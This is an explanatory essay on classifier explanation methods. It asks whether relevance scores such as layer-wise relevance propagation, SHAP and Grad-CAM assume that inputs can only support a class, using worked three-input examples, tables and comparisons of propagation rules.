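# What per-input relevance scores assume when they explain a classifier

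## Class scores, relevance scores and the three roles an input can play

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers can label photographs as "cat" or "no cat", sort newsgroup posts by topic, or assign tissue samples to tumour types. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. They store what they learn as numbers, often millions of them, and no one can tell from reading these numbers why a particular photograph was classified as a cat.

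Many explanation methods try to fill that gap by giving every pixel, word or measurement a number for its contribution to the predicted class. A pathologist can then compare the high-scoring parts of a measurement with known markers of cancer, and an engineer can check whether the high numbers in a photograph fall on the cat or on the sofa. Some pixels have nothing to do with the cat, and others may make "cat" less likely, although it is natural to read the numbers as dividing credit for the prediction among all the pixels. Do these methods presuppose that every pixel, word or measurement is evidence for the predicted class?

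### From inputs to class scores

An input here is one component of what the classifier receives, such as a single pixel rather than the whole image. For each class, the simplest classifiers multiply every input by a weight, add up the products, and add a bias, which is a number that does not depend on the inputs. The result is the class score, also called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes a weight as the strength of a connection and the bias as a constant offset.

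A classifier with three inputs and a bias of zero is enough to show most of what follows. Its score for one class is

score = 3·x1 − 1·x2 + 0·x3

and every input equals 1, so the score is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2.

Few real problems are this simple. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, calls linearity a strong assumption, and people use neural networks largely to avoid it. A network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds its own bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a non-linear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

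The ReLU also makes an input's share hard to determine. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x1 − 2·x2) and both inputs equal 1. The sum is −1, so the output is 0. Raising x1 to 1.5 leaves the output at 0 because the sum is still negative. If x2 were 0, the same rise would increase the output by 0.5. How much x1 matters therefore depends on x2 as well as on the weight of x1. The size of the network adds to the difficulty. The first of the two textbooks builds a small network for handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, a single middle layer and ten class scores. With thirty neurons in the middle layer, that network has 23,820 weights, and every pixel affects every class score through thirty routes.

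### From class scores to probabilities

A class score can be any number, positive or negative. Classifiers commonly turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total over all classes. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

With two classes, a score is easier to interpret as the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of a class divided by the probability of the alternative. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the odds. If the odds are even (1 to 1) before any input counts, which matches the bias of zero, a score of 2 bits means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. (Softmax uses e instead of 2, so a score of 2 there would mean odds of about 7.4 to 1.) The three products change the odds in turn. The product for x1 multiplies them by 8, the one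 for x2 halves them, and the one for x3 leaves them unchanged. Statisticians call such a logarithm the weight of evidence when it measures how much more likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Explanation methods usually work on the score rather than the probability. One reason is that the inputs' separate effects on the probability need not add up to their combined effect, even in a model as simple as the one in the example. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the score by 3 and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 1, so their net contribution is 2, which is the whole score. The same two changes move the probability from 0.8 to 0.33 and from 0.8 to 0.89, which gives a net contribution of about 0.38. But the two inputs together raised the probability by only 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8.

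Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give a further reason to explain the class score rather than the probability in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, a study of tumour typing from mass spectra. In a two-class network, the derivative of the probability p with respect to any input contains the factor p·(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.16 at 0.8 and below 0.01 at 0.99. A method that differentiates the probability would therefore report ever smaller contributions as the network became more certain, even if each input still affected the scores exactly as before. Using the score also has a drawback, because the score of a single class doesn't take the rival classes into account.

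### Relevance scores, heatmaps, baselines and Shapley values

A relevance score is the number that an explanation method gives one input as its contribution to a class score. It applies to one case and one class, so the same pixel can have a high relevance score in one photograph and none in the next. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, list attribution, contribution, class saliency and influence as other names for it. They also point out that the score indicates that an input was important but does not explain why.

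In a linear model, the obvious relevance score is the weight times the input. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* explains that linear models count as transparent because each product is visibly one term of the class score. In the example, the products are 3, −1 and 0.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how an input's weight differs from its contribution. One fund returns 1.05 times the sum put in and the other returns ten times. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these weights and choose the second fund. But if an investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Relevance scores are usually meant to measure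 this kind of contribution. The paper also proves that, with a baseline of zero, five different methods all reduce to weight times input when the model is linear. One of the five is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network to the inputs. Disagreements between these methods therefore come from the non-linear parts of a model.

A heatmap is an image that shows each input's relevance score at that input's position. Red commonly marks positive scores and blue marks negative ones. Researchers often rescale the scores first. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, uses a range from −1 to 1. Rescaling keeps the signs and proportions of the scores but discards their total, so readers cannot tell from the depth of the colours whether a decision was confident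 or marginal.

A baseline is a reference input, such as a black image or a row of zeros, that a method compares with the actual input. Methods need a baseline because they cannot leave an input out of a neural network without retraining it, so they have to replace the input's value with another. Ancona and colleagues note that this is ambiguous, because the replacement is also a legitimate value. A black pixel may stand for "no information" or be part of a photograph of a black cat.

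The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. For a classifier, an input's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when it is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs. In the linear example, x1 adds 3 in all six orders, x2 subtracts 1 and x3 adds nothing, so the Shapley values (with zero as the baseline) are again 3, −1 and 0.

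Shapley values owe much of their standing to a theorem of Lundberg and Lee in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The contributions, together with a constant, add up to the model's output.
- A missing input receives zero.
- If the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution does not fall.

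These conditions allow negative contributions. The theorem also assumes a rule for what the model outputs when it has only some of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of this rule open and that the choice matters. Two analysts who choose different rules can get different Shapley values for the same decision.

### Evidence, counter-evidence and irrelevant inputs

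An input can play one of three roles in a decision. It is evidence for the class if its actual value raises the class score, or makes the class more likely, relative to a stated comparison. It is counter-evidence if its actual value lowers the score or makes the class less likely. It is irrelevant if it does not affect the decision. In the example, x1 is evidence and contributes 3, x2 is counter-evidence and contributes −1, and x3 is irrelevant and contributes 0.

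Several research groups use these roles to describe what a relevance score should express. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires positive scores to mean evidence for the presence of the thing in question and negative scores to mean evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) adds words that are "uninvolved and irrelevant", and Etmann and colleagues ask for values close to zero at such inputs. These accounts describe what scores are intended to mean, and a given method may not achieve this on a given network.

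An input's role depends on its value and the value it is compared with. In the example, x2 is counter-evidence when its value is 1 and the comparison value is 0. If its value were −1 instead, it would be evidence for the class. It would also be evidence for the class if its value were 1 and the comparison value were 2, because the score is one point higher at 1 than at 2. The weight is the same in all three cases.

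Counter-evidence also appears in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues took a network for handwritten digits and blanked out pixels one at a time, starting with those that had the lowest relevance scores. The class score rose, as it should if those pixels had been lowering it. On a much larger network for photographs, the gradient-based methods, which work from the slopes of the score, often got the sign wrong and produced noisy heatmaps. A blue patch in the heatmap of a photograph is therefore a less reliable sign of counter-evidence than a blue patch in the heatmap of a digit.

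"Irrelevant" has three senses in this field. An input is unused by the model if changing it never changes the class score. An input is statistically unrelated to the class if knowing its value alone gives no information about the class. An input is in no minimal explanation if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that fixes the predicted class, where "minimal" means that removing any input from the set would leave the class no longer fixed.

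The different senses of relevance can disagree even in the three-input example. The model does not use x3, but x3 might still be closely related to the class in the world, which only data could show. Now suppose that each input can only be 0 or 1 and that the classifier predicts the class whenever the score is above zero. When x1 is 1, the score is at least 2 whatever x2 and x3 are, so x1 alone fixes the prediction and no minimal explanation contains x2. It is therefore correct to call x2 irrelevant when using minimal explanations, and also correct to call it counter-evidence when using the score.

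### Four possible assumptions

To ask whether a method treats every input as evidence for the class is to run together several things that a method might take for granted. There are at least four:

1. The inputs account for the whole score.
2. No input counts against the class.
3. One can state each input's share without mentioning the other inputs.
4. Whatever matters to the decision is something present in the image, text or measurement, and not something absent from it.

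A method satisfies conservation, also called completeness, if its relevance scores add up to the class score. This can make the relevance scores misleading when the classifier has a bias, because they must include it. In a linear classifier, Bach and colleagues divide the bias equally among the inputs. If the example has a bias of 3, the class score becomes 5 and each input receives one extra point, so the relevance scores are now 4, 0 and 1. These add up correctly, but x2 looks irrelevant and x3, which the model does not use, looks like evidence for the class. With 784 pixels as inputs, each pixel's share of the same bias would be about 0.004, and few readers would notice. A weaker form of conservation keeps the bias out of the explanation by requiring the relevance scores to add up only to the difference between the class score and the baseline's score. If the baseline sets all inputs to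 zero, the classifier still scores 3, so the difference to explain is 2 and the contributions are 3, −1 and 0 as before.

Positivity, the requirement that no relevance score be negative, is separate from conservation. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule they construct only to reject. The rule divides the class score in proportion to the size of each product, ignoring its sign. In the example the sizes are 3, 1 and 0, so the score of 2 splits into 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Conservation holds exactly, but the second input, which was evidence against the class, now counts as evidence for it. They judge this interpretation unrealistic for many classification problems and prefer the signed products. Positivity can also hold without conservation. A saliency map, one of the oldest kinds of heatmap for neural networks, shows the absolute value of the slope of the class score with respect to each input.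 In the example these values are 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 4 rather than the class score of 2.

Separate shares are harder to obtain. Suppose one removes a group of inputs by setting them to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the five methods they compared, the class score changes by the sum of the group's relevance scores for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Three inputs form seven groups, but a method has only three numbers to describe the effects of removing them. Three numbers are enough for a linear model, but not for one where two inputs matter only together, because the method must then divide between them an effect that neither had alone. How much this matters depends on the task. When Ancona and colleagues tested a shallow network that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the sums and the actual changes correlated almost perfectly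 at nearly every group size, so each word contributed more or less independently of its context.

The arithmetic can hide the assumption about presence. In a handwritten zero, the empty space in the middle is a good clue to the digit. If the programmer codes an empty pixel as 0, weight times input gives that pixel a relevance score of 0 however large its weight is. The same happens in the example when x2 is 0. Its product is 0, although the absence of x2 keeps the class score at 3 instead of 2. Other codings are possible. Ancona and colleagues, for instance, coded the background of their digits as −1 and the pen strokes as 1. Recoding x2 this way turns −1·x2 into −½·x2 plus a bias of −½, without changing any prediction. An absent x2 now has the value −1 and a relevance score of +½, so the missing counter-evidence appears as evidence for the class.

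## Do relevance methods assume that every input is evidence for the class?

Few relevance methods need to assume that every input is evidence for the class, because an input that isn't evidence can receive a score of zero. Several well-known methods do make the weaker assumption that no input counts against the class. Whether a method allows negative scores depends largely on what its inventors took the class score to measure. The two 2015 papers that founded relevance propagation differ on this point.

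### What a class score of zero means

Bach and colleagues, who introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), consider a classifier that predicts "cat" when its score is above zero and "no cat" when its score is below zero. A score of exactly zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. A pixel's relevance score measures how far the pixel moved the class score from zero, and in which direction, so negative relevance means evidence against a cat.

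In one test, a classifier had to decide whether an image tile contained a polygon. Some training tiles also contained circles, which had no effect on the correct label. In the resulting heatmap, pixels near polygons had positive scores, pixels near circles had weakly negative scores, and pixels far from any shape had scores near zero. The negative scores reflect how the trained classifier treated circles: it counted them slightly against a polygon, even though the labelling rule made them irrelevant.

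Bach and colleagues also tested whether negative scores mark real evidence against a class. They computed heatmaps for the wrong class "eight" on about a thousand handwritten threes, then swapped black and white in individual pixels, starting with those that had the most negative scores. The network's output for "three" fell sharply, and partway through, the network classified the altered digits as eights. The procedure worked less well on fours with the heatmap for "nine", where it produced a noisy blob on top of a stick and raised the output for "nine" only moderately.

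*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) uses a different kind of class score, which is never negative and measures how much of an object an image contains. The score may be the probability that the object is present or the number of times it occurs. Zero means that the object is absent, and no pixel can lower the score below that.

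### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

The class score of an image x is f(x), and the relevance score of pixel p is R_p(x). Montavon and colleagues call a method conservative if Σ R_p(x) = f(x) for every image, positive if R_p(x) ≥ 0 for every pixel of every image, and consistent if it is both.

The paper acknowledges that requiring every pixel's relevance score to be zero or higher means assuming that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence", that is, that no pixel can contradict the presence or absence of the object.

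Requiring relevance scores to be non-negative is reasonable when the output being explained is an amount. If the output is the number of frogs in a photograph and equals 2, each frog can account for 1 and the grass for 0, whereas a pixel worth −0.3 frogs is hard to interpret. But the network may have arrived at 2 by subtraction, for example by adding up frog-shaped patches and deducting something for the veins of a leaf. The requirement governs how the output is divided among the inputs and doesn't describe how the network computed it.

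Montavon and colleagues trained a network that fits this reading of the score. Its inputs were pairs of handwritten digits, and it had to output 100 if one of the two was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They also applied their method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large networks that sort photographs into a thousand classes. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and a motorcycle's wheels, and showed little relevance on most of the distracting background. When an object was hard to separate from its surroundings, such as a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to the background.

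There is less reason to read the score as an amount for networks like these two. They are trained with the softmax function, and adding the same number to all thousand class scores leaves every probability unchanged. Training therefore doesn't make a score of 0 for "shark" mean that no shark is present. The scores can also be negative, and a negative score has no consistent heatmap, because the values in a consistent heatmap must all be zero or more and add up to the score.

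The preference for positive heatmaps also affects how researchers judge other methods. Montavon and colleagues consider it desirable for a heatmap to have no negative scores. When LRP produced negative scores in the empty areas of their digit images, they listed these among its artefacts. Bach and colleagues had treated such scores as meaningful. In their heatmaps, the open top of a 4 is evidence against "nine", since a 9 would have a stroke there. The two groups used different networks and tasks, so both readings may be right. Inverting the pixels and measuring how the class score changes can settle such a case, but a definition that excludes negative scores rules out Bach and colleagues' reading without any test.

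### Three propagation rules on one example

LRP is a family of rules that all start by assigning the class score to the output neuron as its relevance. They then divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, down to the inputs. The example from the previous section, 3·x1 − 1·x2 + 0·x3, has only one neuron, so a single division is enough. With every input equal to 1, the products of weight and input are 3, −1 and 0, and the relevance to divide is their sum, 2.

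The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to the products and keeps their signs. The shares are 3/2 for the first input, −1/2 for the second and 0 for the third. Since the total relevance is 2, the relevance scores are 3, −1 and 0.

Bach and colleagues note that this division can produce scores of any size when the positive and negative products nearly cancel, because their sum is then close to zero. One remedy is to add a small constant, called a stabiliser, to a positive sum (or subtract it from a negative one) before dividing. With a stabiliser of 2, the inputs in the example receive 3/4 and −1/4 of the relevance, or 1.5 and −0.5, and the other half of the class score is not assigned to any input. The stabiliser also changes how much counter-evidence a reader sees. On photographs, heatmaps with a stabiliser of 0.01 contained much more negative relevance than heatmaps with a stabiliser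 of 100. Bach and colleagues suggest that most negative scores come from neurons with nearly balanced inputs, which a stabiliser dampens most. They checked this on only a small number of images.

The alpha-beta rule is a second remedy. It divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative products:

R_i = (α · z_i⁺ / Σz⁺ − β · z_i⁻ / Σz⁻) · R, with α − β = 1

Here z_i⁺ is the product for input i if that product is positive, z_i⁻ is the product if it is negative, and R is the neuron's relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive products together receive twice the relevance, which is 4, and the negative products receive minus the relevance, which is −2. Each side has only one member in the example, so the scores are 4, −2 and 0. (This is the notation of Montavon and colleagues. Bach and colleagues write α + β = 1, so the same setting appears in their paper as α = 2 and β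 = −1.)

The z-plus rule is the special case with α = 1 and β = 0. It leaves out the negative products and divides all the relevance among the positive ones, which gives 2, 0 and 0.

All three sets of scores add up to 2, so conservation is no reason to prefer one of them. The second input scores −1 under the basic rule, −2 under the alpha-beta rule and 0 under the z-plus rule. The third input, which the model does not use, also scores 0 under the z-plus rule. A pathologist with a z-plus heatmap therefore could not tell tissue that is evidence against a tumour from an empty part of the slide.

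Montavon and colleagues' derivation of the z-plus rule explains this zero. They look for a root, an input near the actual one where the score is zero. Each input's relevance is the slope of the score at the root times the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root. This is the first-order part of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slopes there. They apply the procedure to one neuron at a time because finding a good root for a whole deep network is slow and may fail.

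Each rule corresponds to a different way of searching for the root. For the basic rule, all the inputs shrink together towards zero. For the z-plus rule, inputs with negative weights keep their actual values and only the others shrink. In the example, x2 stays at 1 while x1 falls to 1/3, where the score is 3·(1/3) − 1 = 0. x1 has changed by 2/3, so its relevance is 3·(2/3) = 2. The relevance of x2 is zero because x2 is held fixed during the search, and it would still be zero if x2 had a much larger negative weight, as long as the score stayed at 2.

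If the inputs can take any value, Montavon and colleagues use the nearest root. In the example this is the point (0.4, 1.2, 1), and the relevance scores are 1.8, 0.2 and 0. The second input has a positive score although its product is negative. It would have to rise from 1 to 1.2 to reach the root, and a value of 1 favours the class compared with 1.2. The same holds for any sufficiently smooth function, because the smallest change that brings the class score to zero moves every input it changes in the direction that lowers that score, so no relevance score is negative. The positive signs therefore result from the choice of comparison point, and a different point can reverse them.

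The paper uses another variant for pixels, which have a smallest and a largest possible value. This variant searches for the root in the direction of the values that would be worst for the class. If pixel values range from −0.5 to 1.5, as in the paper's digit images, it also happens to give the example scores of 1.8, 0.2 and 0.

### How much counter-evidence the alpha-beta rule reports

The alpha-beta rule keeps the signs of the products but not their sizes. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative scores that a neuron passes back always total half of the positive ones, as Bach and colleagues note. They consider this reasonable for rectified linear units, which are active only when the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. But that argument supports an upper limit on the negative scores, not a fixed ratio. The following table shows what happens in the example if only the weight of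 x2 changes.

| Weight of x2 | Class score | x2 under the basic rule | x1 under the alpha-beta rule | x2 under the alpha-beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 | 5.8 | −2.9 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

As x2 becomes stronger counter-evidence, its alpha-beta score moves towards zero. It receives −2.9 when it barely matters and −0.1 when it almost cancels the whole decision. A blue patch in an alpha-beta heatmap therefore shows evidence against the class, but the depth of the blue is a poor guide to how strong that evidence is.

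The formula also fails when a neuron has no negative products. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, point out that it then divides by zero, and that programs usually just drop the undefined term. If x2 is 0 in the example, the class score is 3, and such a program assigns x1 a relevance of 6, twice the score, with no negative relevance to offset it. In a small network that Gibaru and Nyiri work through by hand, the input relevances add up to 18 although the output is 6. They propose giving all the relevance to whichever group of products, positive or negative, is not empty, so x1 would receive 3.

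The repair restores conservation, but a tiny change in an input can still make the relevance scores jump. Suppose x2 rises from 0 to 0.001, which lowers the class score from 3 to 2.999. The relevance of x1 rises from 3 to 5.998, and that of x2 falls from 0 to −2.999. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that scores under their repaired rule can jump when a hidden neuron switches on and supplies the first contribution of its sign. Scores under the z-plus rule do not jump at such points.

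Gibaru and Nyiri also show that the basic, alpha-beta and z-plus rules all solve the same optimisation problem. Each rule finds a flow of relevance that loses nothing and keeps, at every neuron, the proportions of a chosen reference, which is a set of numbers from the network's forward computation. The signed products give the basic rule, the positive products alone give the z-plus rule, and a weighted combination gives the alpha-beta rule. If the reference contains no negative numbers, every relevance score has the sign of the class score. Gibaru and Nyiri add that their theorem doesn't single out one reference or guarantee that the heatmap is faithful to the network. An analyst therefore has to decide on other grounds whether negative scores are appropriate.

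A relevance method that gives no negative scores can count evidence against a class as support for it. In the notation of Bach and colleagues, setting α and β both to 1/2 assigns half of the relevance to the positive contributions and half to the negative ones, both with a positive sign. The scores in the example are then 1, 1 and 0, so the input that lowers the class score gets the same positive relevance as the one that raises it.

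### What consistency leaves open

A method can be consistent without showing which inputs matter. Montavon and colleagues describe one method that divides the class score evenly among all the pixels of every image, and another that assigns the whole score to the first pixel. Both are conservative and positive, and therefore consistent. In the three-input example, the first method gives every input a score of 2/3, including the one that the model does not use.

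The numerical tests in the digit experiment would not have detected this. Montavon and colleagues checked conservation by plotting the sum of the relevance scores against the network's output, and positivity by counting how often negative scores occurred. Their images had 1,568 pixels (28 by 56), so a heatmap with 100/1,568, or about 0.064, at every pixel would have passed both tests for an output of 100. Their evidence that their own method does better is that its heatmaps visibly follow the outline of the right digit. They acknowledge that they cannot list every property a good heatmap should have, and they leave the rest to the choice of algorithm.

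Bach and colleagues also suggest requiring that, if a neuron's relevance and the sum of its products are both positive, an input with a larger positive product receives at least as much relevance as an input with a smaller one. Dividing the relevance equally satisfies this requirement too, because "at least as much" allows equal shares. A method needs a separate condition to keep irrelevant inputs from receiving relevance. Lundberg and Lee's theorem includes the condition that a missing input receives zero, but this doesn't cover inputs that are present but unused. Covering those requires a stronger condition, that an input which never changes the class score receives zero.

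A consistent heatmap can also hide conflicting evidence. Suppose the class score is x1 − x2 and both inputs equal 1. The score is 0, so a consistent heatmap has to be empty, as it would be if both inputs were 0. Montavon and colleagues intend this result, since they want an image without the object to have zero relevance everywhere rather than equal amounts of positive and negative relevance. If the score measures how much of an object is present, both empty heatmaps are correct, because the object is absent in both cases. But the cases differ if the score is used to make a decision. When both inputs are 0, there is no evidence, whereas when both are 1, two pieces of evidence cancel out and a small change to either could change the result.

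Multiplying weight by input distinguishes the two cases, giving scores of 1 and −1 in the first and 0 and 0 in the second. The alpha-beta rule does not help much. If x1 rises to 1.01, the class score is 0.01, and the alpha-beta rule gives scores of 0.02 and −0.01, while the basic rule gives 1.01 and −1. The opposing contributions are about a hundred times as large as the class score, but of the two heatmaps, only the basic rule's shows this.

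### Biases under conservation

Under conservation, a bias can greatly distort the relevance scores. Suppose a classifier has one input, x1, and computes the score 0.01·x1 + 5. If x1 is 1, the score is 5.01, and changing x1 to 0 would lower it by only 0.01. But conservation requires x1 to receive all 5.01, because it is the only input. The heatmap then overstates the effect of x1 by a factor of about 500.

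The basic rule of Bach and colleagues, in its original form, avoids this. It divides by a sum that includes the bias, so x1 receives 0.01/5.01 of the relevance, or 0.01, and the bias receives the remaining 5. The relevance of the input then no longer adds up to the class score. Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute the remainder over the inputs if necessary, which brings back the score of 5.01.

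The z-plus rule has the same problem if its denominator includes only the products of inputs and weights and leaves out the bias. The input's share is then 0.01/0.01, so its relevance is again 5.01. Montavon and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by requiring every bias to be zero or negative. Under that condition a blank input produces a score of zero, so there is always a root among the valid inputs. With a bias of 5, the nearest root is at x1 = −500, a value that no pixel has.

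Negative biases cause less trouble, but they get no score of their own. The z-plus rule deducts a negative bias from the relevance of the inputs with positive products, exactly as it does with counter-evidence. If the three-input example had a constant −1 in place of x2, the rule would still give x1 a relevance of 2.

Large networks such as CaffeNet and GoogleNet have positive biases, so Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that can receive relevance. In the one-input example, x1 then receives 0.01 and the bias receives 5. The total is still 5.01, but the heatmap shows only the 0.01 assigned to the input.

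To measure the biases' share in practice, Gibaru and Nyiri explained the decisions of VGG-16, an established image classifier, on 200 photographs and gave every bias its own relevance score. The next table shows the average share of the class score that went to the biases and how much of the relevance in the pixel heatmaps was negative. The alpha-beta rule in the table is their repaired version.

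| Rule | Share of the class score given to biases | Share of pixel relevance that is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 92% | 50% |
| Alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1) | 32% | 20% |
| z-plus rule | 16% | 0% |

The network and the photographs were the same in every row, so how much of a decision comes from the biases depends on the rule. The 92% figure is high because the basic rule's positive and negative pixel scores nearly cancel, leaving most of the net score to the biases, so it doesn't mean that the pixels hardly mattered.

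In the one-input example, the bias contributes 5 whatever the input is. In a deep network, however, a hidden neuron's bias affects the class score only if the neuron is active, which depends partly on the pixels. Such a bias is therefore not wholly separate from the image. Giving it a separate score keeps it from inflating the scores of unimportant pixels, but leaves out the role of the pixels that activated the neuron.

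### Other common methods, sorted by sign

The definitions of other well-known methods show whether they can report counter-evidence. The table applies these methods to the three-input example, using zero as the baseline where a method needs one.

| Method | Can a score be negative? | Scores for x1, x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Yes | 3, −1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 3, −1, 0 |
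| SHAP | Yes | 3, −1, 0 |
| LIME | Yes | 3, −1, 0 |
| Saliency map (absolute slope) | No | 3, 1, 0 |
| Sensitivity analysis (squared slope) | No | proportional to 9, 1, 0 |
| Excitation Backprop | No | 1, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | No | one score per image region |

The first four methods agree here because the model is linear. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the slope of the class score at the actual image. Gibaru and Nyiri show that it gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule on networks built from rectified linear units and max-pooling, a step that passes on only the largest of several values. Integrated Gradients instead uses the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the image, and multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline. SHAP is the family of methods that approximate Shapley values.

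LIME removes parts from many copies of the input, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them. Its coefficients are the relevance scores. If removing a part means setting it to zero, and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, LIME recovers the weights of the example exactly. None of these four methods assumes that inputs can only support the class, although a user can still choose to display only the positive scores.

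The other methods lose the sign in different ways. Saliency maps and sensitivity analysis measure how strongly the class score reacts to a small change in an input, so a score of 1 for x2 means that x2 matters, but not whether increasing it would raise or lower the class score. Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis as a special case of their approach in which the comparison point is extremely close to the image. The class score at that point is almost the same as at the image, and the heatmap explains only the tiny difference. They conclude that the relative sizes of the relevance scores are meaningful but their total is not.

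Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern occurs in each region of the image. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, and applies a ReLU. If the sums for three regions were 3, −1 and 0, the heatmap would show 3, 0 and 0. Excitation Backprop, in its basic form, sends a total of 1 down through the network along positive weights only, dividing it in proportion to the products of activation and weight. This is the same as the z-plus rule except for the scale of the scores.

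Whether a user can recover the negative values depends on when a method removes them. A user of Grad-CAM can leave out the final ReLU and see which regions had negative sums, and a user of saliency maps can leave out the absolute value and see the direction of each slope. The z-plus rule and Excitation Backprop don't allow this, because they discard the negative products at every neuron as they work back from the output to the input. In deep networks, this also makes the heatmaps for different classes more and more alike.

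Keeping the signs does not necessarily produce a better heatmap. Gibaru and Nyiri divided their 200 photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blurred the patches one after another, once from highest to lowest relevance and once in the opposite order. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means that the heatmap better identifies what the network relies on. The gap was 0.431 for both the z-plus rule and the repaired alpha-beta rule, but only 0.053 for the basic rule, which is barely better than a random heatmap.

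A heatmap that correctly marks counter-evidence should have an advantage in this test, since blurring patches of counter-evidence first would raise the class score. The alpha-beta rule's negative scores brought no such advantage on these photographs. The basic rule's scores alternate between positive and negative from one pixel to the next, and because the test works on whole patches, they largely cancel within a patch before the blurring begins. The result therefore shows that the basic rule poorly identifies which regions matter, but doesn't show whether its negative scores for single pixels are wrong.

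## What is lost when only positive relevance is passed back

The z-plus rule discards all negative products, so its heatmaps for different classes become more and more alike in a deep network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a mathematical reason for this and measured the effect on three image classifiers.

### Why heatmaps for different classes converge

Under the z-plus rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it, and no share is negative. The shares depend on the image but not on the class, which only determines where the relevance starts. One can write the shares for a layer as a matrix, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. The heatmap is then

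Z1 · Z2 · … · Zn · v

where Z1 to Zn are the matrices of the layers and v contains the score of the explained class, with zeros for all other classes.

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| To lower neuron 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two classes, A and B, each have a score of 1. The relevance for A starts at the first output neuron, and the relevance for B starts at the second. The next table shows how much of each class's relevance reaches the first input. The second input receives the rest.

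| Number of layers | First input, class A | First input, class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.6667 | 0.6666 | 0.0001 |

After ten layers, the first input receives two thirds of the relevance for either class. If the score for B were 5, both relevance scores for B would be five times as large, but a heatmap rescaled to a fixed range would look the same.

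Sixt and colleagues illustrate this with a shrinking cone. Each column of the matrix is an arrow in a plane, with the first input's relevance on one axis and the second's on the other. After one layer, the arrows for A and B are about 42 degrees apart. Every heatmap lies between them, because adding arrows with non-negative weights always gives an arrow inside the cone they form. The next layer produces two new arrows inside that cone, 17 degrees apart, and a third layer reduces the angle to 7 degrees.

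Their theorem covers an infinite product of non-negative matrices. The product converges to a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column, under these conditions:

- The matrices do not grow without limit in size, and their entries approach fixed values.
- In the limit, no column consists only of zeros, so every neuron passes some relevance on.
- In the limit, no two columns are orthogonal. For non-negative columns, this means that any two neurons pass relevance to at least one common neuron below.

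The last condition fails if each neuron passes all its relevance to one neuron that receives relevance from no other. The two classes in the example would then stay separate no matter how many layers there were. The proof is based on the largest angle between any two columns. This angle never grows, and it shrinks to zero unless the matrices approach one of the excluded forms.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged exponentially to a single direction, reaching it to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

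Dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons below, meet the conditions. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image. Neurons at distant positions share no inputs, so the relevance first converges separately at each position. The fine detail of a heatmap can therefore become independent of the class while the division of relevance between large regions still depends on the class.

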